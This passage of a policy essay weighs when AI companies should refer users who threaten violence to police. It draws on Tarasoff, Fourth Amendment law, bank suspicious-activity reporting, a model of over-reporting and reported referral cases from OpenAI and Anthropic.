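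Tatiana Tarasoff's parents sued, and in Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The majority wrote, "The protective privilege ends where the public peril begins." California's legislature later limited the duty to cases in which the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

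A provider is in a weaker position than the psychologist, who had met Poddar, was trained to assess him, and could ask another question at the next appointment. An AI company has a transcript and perhaps no reliable name for the user. But the transcript contains the user's exact words, and the company chose to build a product that people confide in about such things. A court that extended *Tarasoff* to chatbots should probably keep California's later limits. The duty might then apply in Case D, where the user named a school, but it would not apply to the 300 requests for help with a nerve agent in Case C, because they identified no victim.

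In the Tarasoff case, the psychologist told the police about his patient's threat, but the patient still killed Tarasoff. Reasonable care may therefore mean warning the person in danger, which a provider can't do if it knows only that person's first name.

There is also some evidence that a duty to warn can backfire. William Clark, a judge who dissented from the main holding in *Tarasoff*, predicted that patients would avoid treatment or hide violent thoughts if therapists had to disclose them. The economist Griffin Edwards compared American states before and after they adopted mandatory duties to warn, and estimated in 2014 that the laws raised homicides by about 5%. The estimate is far from conclusive, because states differ in many ways that affect murder rates, but it is a reason not to assume that more warnings mean fewer deaths.

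### Why Congress can't simply order providers to search

Some people would go further and require providers to look for dangerous users. In the United States, such a law could make the resulting evidence unusable.

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government. It doesn't restrict private companies, so the police can usually act on what a company finds when it searches for its own reasons. But a company that searches on the government's behalf becomes the government's agent, and the amendment then applies to its searches. In Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association (1989), the Supreme Court applied the amendment to drug tests that private railways carried out under federal rules. The Court applied it even to tests that the rules allowed but didn't require, because the government had strongly encouraged them.

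If Congress ordered AI providers to scan every conversation for signs of violence, defendants could argue that the government had searched their chats without a warrant. They would also have to show that they could reasonably expect the chats to be private, and the provider's terms might weaken that claim. If they succeeded, a court might exclude the conversation from the trial, so the law could make them harder to convict.

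Section 2258A avoids this problem because it requires companies to report what they know about but doesn't require them to search. Courts have generally accepted that a duty to report doesn't turn a company into a government agent. But because the duty depends on knowledge, a cautious company has a reason to monitor less. A provider that stopped monitoring for violence would have little to report and would break no reporting law.

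Human review before a referral also makes it less likely that investigators will need a warrant to read the conversation. In United States v. Wilson (2021), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that an investigator needed a warrant to open images that Google's software had matched to known abuse material, because no Google employee had opened them. Other appeals courts have disagreed in similar cases.

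### Businesses that already report attempts

Some companies outside the AI industry already report customers who tried to do something and failed. American banks file suspicious activity reports on transactions "conducted or attempted", so a bank may report a customer who asks to wire suspicious money but walks out when the clerk asks a question. In Europe, shops and online marketplaces must report suspicious attempts to buy explosives precursors, ordinary chemicals that people can turn into bombs.

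| | US banks | EU sellers of precursors | OpenAI on violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Legal duty | Legal duty | Company policy |
| Trigger | Suspicion about a transaction, generally of $5,000 or more | Reasonable grounds to suspect a link to illegal explosives | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others |
| Deadline | 30 days, or up to 60 if there is no known suspect | 24 hours | None in the April 2026 statement |
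| Recipient | The Treasury's financial crime agency, FinCEN | A national contact point | Police |

The chemical seller is the closer comparison, because the danger is physical and a refused customer may try another shop. The EU regulation of 2019 lists warning signs, such as a customer who cannot explain what the chemical is for, wants an unusual quantity, refuses to prove their identity or insists on paying in cash.

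Several of these signs would be useless to an AI provider. People routinely ask chatbots about things they don't understand, and few explain why. A customer who tries to buy 40 litres of concentrated hydrogen peroxide has also gone further than someone who only asks what it does. He has found a shop, is ready to pay, and might have left with the means to do harm, so his attempt is closer to Posner's nonrefundable ticket than to a refused prompt.

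When banks report suspicious activity routinely, most reports seem to lead to nothing that the bank can see. FinCEN received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. In a 2018 study, the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, surveyed 19 banks that had filed about 640,000 reports in a year. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on about 4% of reports. The banks wanted lighter rules, so they had reason to stress the low figure, and investigators can search the database of reports without contacting the bank.

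Banks are not allowed to tell customers about the reports they file on them, and the law protects banks from being sued for filing. Both rules encourage reporting but make mistakes harder to correct. An AI provider may also need to keep a referral secret while the police look into it. If the police find nothing, the provider should normally tell the user, who otherwise has no chance to correct a false suspicion that may stay in a police file for years.

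### How too many reports can hide the important ones

The economist Előd Takáts explained how this happens in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), which models money-laundering enforcement. In the model, a bank watches its customers' transactions and has some idea of how suspicious each one is, but the government sees only whether the bank filed a report. The government fines the bank if it fails to report a transaction that turns out to be criminal.

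Let *p* be the probability that a transaction is criminal, *F* the fine for missing a criminal one and *r* the cost of filing a report. In a simplified version that assumes the government eventually discovers every crime, the bank files when

*p* > *r* / *F*.

A higher fine lowers the bank's threshold for reporting, so it starts to report transactions that are less suspicious. At first this helps, because the bank reports serious cases it would otherwise have ignored. Past a certain point, nearly all the extra reports are about harmless transactions, and investigators can no longer find the serious ones. If the bank reported every transaction, its reports would give the government no information about which ones were suspicious.

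The invented provider with 100 million accounts shows how large the effect could be. Its detector flagged about 100,900 people, 900 of them dangerous. Its reviewers upheld 2,810 of the flags, including 810 on dangerous people. Suppose a referral costs the company 1 unit and the police can investigate 3,000 people.

If the penalty for silence is 50, the company refers anyone with more than a 2% chance of being dangerous. That covers the 2,810 people whose flags its reviewers upheld, and the police can investigate them all. If the penalty is 2,000, the threshold falls to 0.05%. About 0.09% of the people whose flags were dismissed are dangerous, so the company refers them too, bringing the total to 100,900. If the police pick 3,000 of these people at random, they reach about 27 who are dangerous, compared with 810 under the lower penalty.

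Police wouldn't pick cases at random, and a provider could attach an estimate of the risk to each referral. But a company that fears a huge penalty has a reason to mark every case as urgent. Takáts found American data consistent with his model. After penalties rose in the early 2000s, banks filed many more reports, while prosecutions for money laundering fell. He proposed lower fines and a fee for each report, so that banks would file only those they thought worthwhile.

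Reports of child abuse material already have a similar problem. Irish police received 4,192 referrals in 2020 from NCMEC, the US centre that collects these reports, and confirmed that 852 of them, about 20%, contained abuse material, according to the Irish Council for Civil Liberties. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* shows that the company alone filed 126,597 reports with NCMEC in the first half of 2026. Several reports can concern the same user or image, so the number of people reported is smaller. In its April proposals, OpenAI recommends bundling reports by user or incident, because investigators waste time on duplicates and on reports that lack basic details.

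### Threats, diaries and requests for help

The referrals that have become public mostly concern people who told a model what they were going to do, which differs from asking for help and being refused. A threat that reaches another person can be a crime whether or not the model does anything. A failed request shows that someone wanted something dangerous, but it may not contain a threat.

In the Brazilian case, a 36-year-old man in Espírito Santo state allegedly told ChatGPT that he would hire a gunman to kill his eight-year-old son to avoid paying child support. According to Correio Braziliense's *IA leva homem à prisão por tramar assassinato* (2026), he also mentioned attacks on schools, churches and officials, and used the program as a kind of diary. OpenAI told the FBI, which alerted Brazil's justice ministry. The state police received the tip on 16 June 2026 and arrested him on 19 June,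 a day before the date he had given. He admitted the conversations but denied that he meant to kill the boy. Police seized his phone to find out whether he had hired anyone.

A verdict may take a long time. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the man spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty. The referral may have saved a child's life if the man meant what he wrote, but if he didn't, he lost almost two months of his freedom over a diary. Nothing made public so far, such as a payment or a message to a gunman, shows whether he meant it.

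Anthropic's best-known referral led to an arrest in Florida. On 26 September 2026, a woman allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and the next day she wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's system flagged the messages, its staff read them, and the company contacted law enforcement. Deputies arrested her at home without incident. She, too, said that she used AI like a diary. Prosecutors charged her with making a written threat of violence. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) identifies this as a second-degree felony. The October news reports mention no conviction, and her first court appearance on the charge was set for 2 November.

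Her diary remark could matter in court. The Florida law covers threats sent in a way that lets another person view them. Anthropic's reviewers did view hers, but she may not have expected a person to. In Counterman v. Colorado (2023), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must show at least that the speaker consciously disregarded the risk that others would take the words as a threat of violence. Someone who thinks she is writing to a machine may not have considered that risk. Whether she intended to carry out an attack is a separate question, and it mattered most to the deputies.

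OpenAI told the FBI about a 25-year-old Florida man who had written in March that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, according to Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*. 0dev's *OpenAI reports Florida man to FBI over ChatGPT murder threats* adds that he pleaded guilty to aggravated stalking and written threats to kill, and received eight years' probation. The stalking charge was based on how he had treated her as well as on what he had typed.

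Anthropic's earlier referral in San Francisco had a less clear outcome. One Friday in August, a user claimed to have bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. The company told the police the following Tuesday and banned the account. The man said he had been joking, and the police had neither arrested nor charged him by 4 September, according to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026). Nearly four days is a long time to wait if the staff believed him, though it isn't clear when anyone first read the message. The company was also judging a threat against its own chief executive, which is a good reason to have clear rules about who decides.

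The case most like a failed request is from France. Particle News' *FBI flag of ChatGPT threat leads to RAID arrest in Strasbourg* describes a 37-year-old man who asked ChatGPT how to get a gun to kill an intelligence agent. The FBI alerted the French authorities, and an elite police unit arrested him on 3 April but found no weapon. Prosecutors dropped the case because he had only asked an AI questions, and he was then hospitalized involuntarily. The prosecutor said he had a history of psychiatric problems.

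Most referrals of failed requests will probably end this way, because asking a model for help usually falls short of a criminal attempt. The visit may still have been worthwhile. A man who wants to kill someone and is mentally ill may need help urgently, but a team trained for armed sieges may be poorly suited to providing it.

A retraction may not prevent an arrest. Police in Daytona Beach, Florida, arrested a 15-year-old on 30 October after she allegedly typed "how to kill the president" and "im just kidding" on a school laptop (Frigerio, 2026, *Florida teen arrested for typing 'how to kill the president'*). The user in Case D, who took back a threat against a school, could also be arrested if a provider passed on the conversation without carefully explaining what followed the threat.

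### What "over 200" leaves out

OpenAI said the more than 200 referrals it made between July and September 2026 were useful in "disrupting violent plots". Rijo points out that the company gave no breakdown by country or agency, no number of arrests or charges, and no figure for any earlier quarter. It also didn't say how many conversations its staff had considered.

Without those figures, 200 referrals could be too many or too few. In October 2025 OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million, which would make 200 referrals one for every four million users, so the company doesn't seem to be reporting everyone who says something alarming. But if police found nobody dangerous in 150 of the 200 visits, its threshold may be too low. If they found real plots in nearly all of them, the company is probably missing others.

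OpenAI supported its claim with links to two news stories. One was about the Brazilian arrest, which happened before the quarter began, and no one has shown that it stopped a plot. In any case, two examples chosen by OpenAI couldn't establish a success rate.

The company's other figures suggest that most urgent disclosures now start with OpenAI rather than the police. Governments sent it ten emergency requests for user data in the second half of 2025, and it disclosed data in response to one. They sent 28 in the first half of 2026. OpenAI may be consistent in rejecting most emergency requests while volunteering 200 cases a quarter, since it knows more about its own flags than about a stranger's claim of an emergency. But the difference means that OpenAI's own threshold for disclosure matters more than the rules for answering governments.

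The most useful addition to OpenAI's planned safety report would be a table of the outcomes of its referrals to the police. It would show how many the police acted on, how many led to a charge, a conviction or medical help, and how many involved people who turned out to pose no threat. OpenAI would need to get this information from the police, who may often refuse to share it or lose track of cases. Even the outcomes of a random sample of 50 referrals would be far more useful than the total number of referrals.

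### Should the threshold be lower?

A murder can't be undone, while an innocent person can recover from most police inquiries. A large enough benefit justifies a referral even if the user is probably harmless, under the rule that a provider should act when the probability of danger exceeds *C* / (*C* + *B*), where *C* is the harm of a mistaken inquiry and *B* is the benefit of preventing the crime. If preventing a school shooting is worth 99 times the harm of a mistaken inquiry, the threshold is 1%.

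Police can also combine a chat with information that the provider lacks. Suppose reviewers think there is a 5% chance that a user is planning an attack, which is odds of 1 to 19. Officers then discover that the user's family reported violent threats last month. If such reports are 20 times as common among people who plan attacks as among other flagged users, the odds rise to 20 to 19, a probability of about 51%. The chat and the family's report might together justify a search, though neither was enough alone. If the police find nothing, they can lower the estimate and close the case.

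This is a strong argument for letting someone outside the company look at a worrying case. It is a weaker argument for more police visits, because it depends on officers quietly checking their records before deciding what to do. The police in Tumbler Ridge already had several warning signs, and another might not have changed anything.

The harm of a mistaken visit, *C*, is also easy to underestimate. It may be half an hour of embarrassment, or it may be a death if armed officers expect a killer and a frightened person reaches for a phone. When OpenAI explained why it hadn't referred the Tumbler Ridge account, it said that officers who turn up unannounced could distress a young person. Edelson PC's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, an advertisement by a law firm that sues OpenAI, quotes this explanation as a sign of misplaced priorities. The reason is a good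 one when applied to the thousands of teenagers who will never hurt anybody, though it sounds feeble after eight deaths.

People in distress may also stop talking to the model. Digital Watch's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* notes that OpenAI directs suicidal users to professional help instead of contacting the police about them. But many people are both a danger to themselves and angry at someone else in the same conversation. A man who types that he wants to kill his brother and then himself won't know which policy applies to him. If he fears a police visit, he may say nothing, and the model can't encourage him to call anyone for help.

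Police are more trustworthy in some countries than in others. In 2005 a Chinese court sentenced the journalist Shi Tao to ten years in prison, partly based on account information from Yahoo. Yahoo was answering an official demand, so an AI company that volunteers a user's information would have less excuse. A user who writes about overthrowing a dictator may meet every criterion for planned violence. Before referring a user to police in another country, a provider should consider what they are likely to do to that person, and it should not refer anyone to a government that tortures suspects. This leaves some potential victims in those countries with less protection, and there may be no good way to avoid that.

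Finally, officers may receive only part of a conversation. The Brazilian suspect's lawyer says that OpenAI passed on his client's messages without ChatGPT's replies. Without the replies, it is hard to tell what question a message such as "yes, tonight" answers, or whether the user and the model were writing a story together. Diniz (2026), in *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso*, reports that experts in Brazil also stressed that the whole conversation must be examined before it is treated as evidence.

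On balance, the case for a lower threshold is convincing when the user has stated a violent purpose and named a victim, even if the timing is vague. It is much weaker for refused requests about dangerous subjects. In Case C the possible harm is immense, but nobody knows the user's purpose, and 300 refused requests aren't obviously an emergency. The provider could describe the requests to government weapons specialists without identifying the account, and ask which further signs would worry them. If it then found evidence that the user had a laboratory or had ordered materials, it should immediately tell the authorities who the user is.

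### Telling someone other than the police

A provider that is worried about a user, but not sure enough to call the police, may be able to tell someone else. For a teenager, the most obvious choice is a parent. In July, Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* that OpenAI would notify parents when it closes a teenager's account over violence. Parents don't get access to the conversations. OpenAI's separate alerts about acute distress give parents only the information they need to keep the teenager safe.

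A parent can lock up a gun, ask the teenager about it or call a doctor the same evening. But a parent may be violent, or the teenager may be a danger to the parent, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker was to her mother. Before notifying a parent, a reviewer should check whether the conversation mentions abuse at home or threatens a family member. The notices reach only families who have linked their accounts, and probably miss many of the teenagers whose parents are least attentive.

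OpenAI announced in April that adult users would be able to choose a trusted contact, whom the company could notify if the user seemed to need support. The user's consent solves much of the privacy problem, but someone planning a murder is unlikely to choose a contact. Crisis services can help people who would never name one, but usually only if they agree to call.

Schools offer a better-tested alternative for threats like the one in Case D. Many American schools have threat assessment teams, in which an administrator, a counsellor and often a police officer decide together whether a student's threat is serious. Dewey Cornell and colleagues published a randomised trial of the method in 2012, covering 201 students who had made threats at 40 Virginia schools. Students in schools trained in the method had about four times the odds of receiving counselling, and about a third of the odds of a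 long suspension, compared with students in the other schools. The trial shows that adults can take a threat seriously without treating every student who makes one as a criminal, but it was too small to show whether the method prevents shootings, which are very rare.

NCMEC reviews reports of child abuse material before it passes them to the police. A similar specialist body could review AI providers' reports about violence. It could employ psychologists and former investigators, who would decide whether a person should get a call from a counsellor or a visit from a police officer. It could also compare reports from several companies, and so notice if three of them had each banned the same person. Because it would hold a list of people whom companies suspect of violent thoughts, it would need strict limits on how long it kept names and who could search them.

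If the US Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, its emergency exception allows a provider to send a conversation to a public authority, such as a police department or a county's mental health team, but not to a private counselling service. The provider could still send it to a private service if the user had consented in advance. Congress could also extend the exception to approved crisis services, which seems a more useful reform than heavily fining providers that fail to report.

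### What a referral should contain

The recipient of a report can judge a case only by what the provider sends. OpenAI's April proposals on child safety list what a good report includes, and most of the items would also suit a report about threats of violence: who the user is, what they wrote, where they seem to be, when it happened, and whether they tried repeatedly. The company recommends including enough of the chat to make its meaning clear, without unnecessary personal data.

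When reporting a failed attempt, the provider should also include any evidence in the user's favour. Officers need to see the model's replies, including its refusals, and any retraction or sign of fiction. The provider should also tell them what it doesn't know. Police may send a tactical team if they are told only "user planning school attack", but may make a phone call instead if they are told "user described attacking this school, gave no date, mentioned no weapon, and withdrew the statement an hour later, before any warning".

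A person should write that summary, and a second person should check it before it goes out, unless an attack seems to be minutes away. The provider should keep an exact copy of what it sent. If the police arrest someone, the defence can then check whether the provider left anything out. If the police find nothing, the provider can ask them to correct their file.
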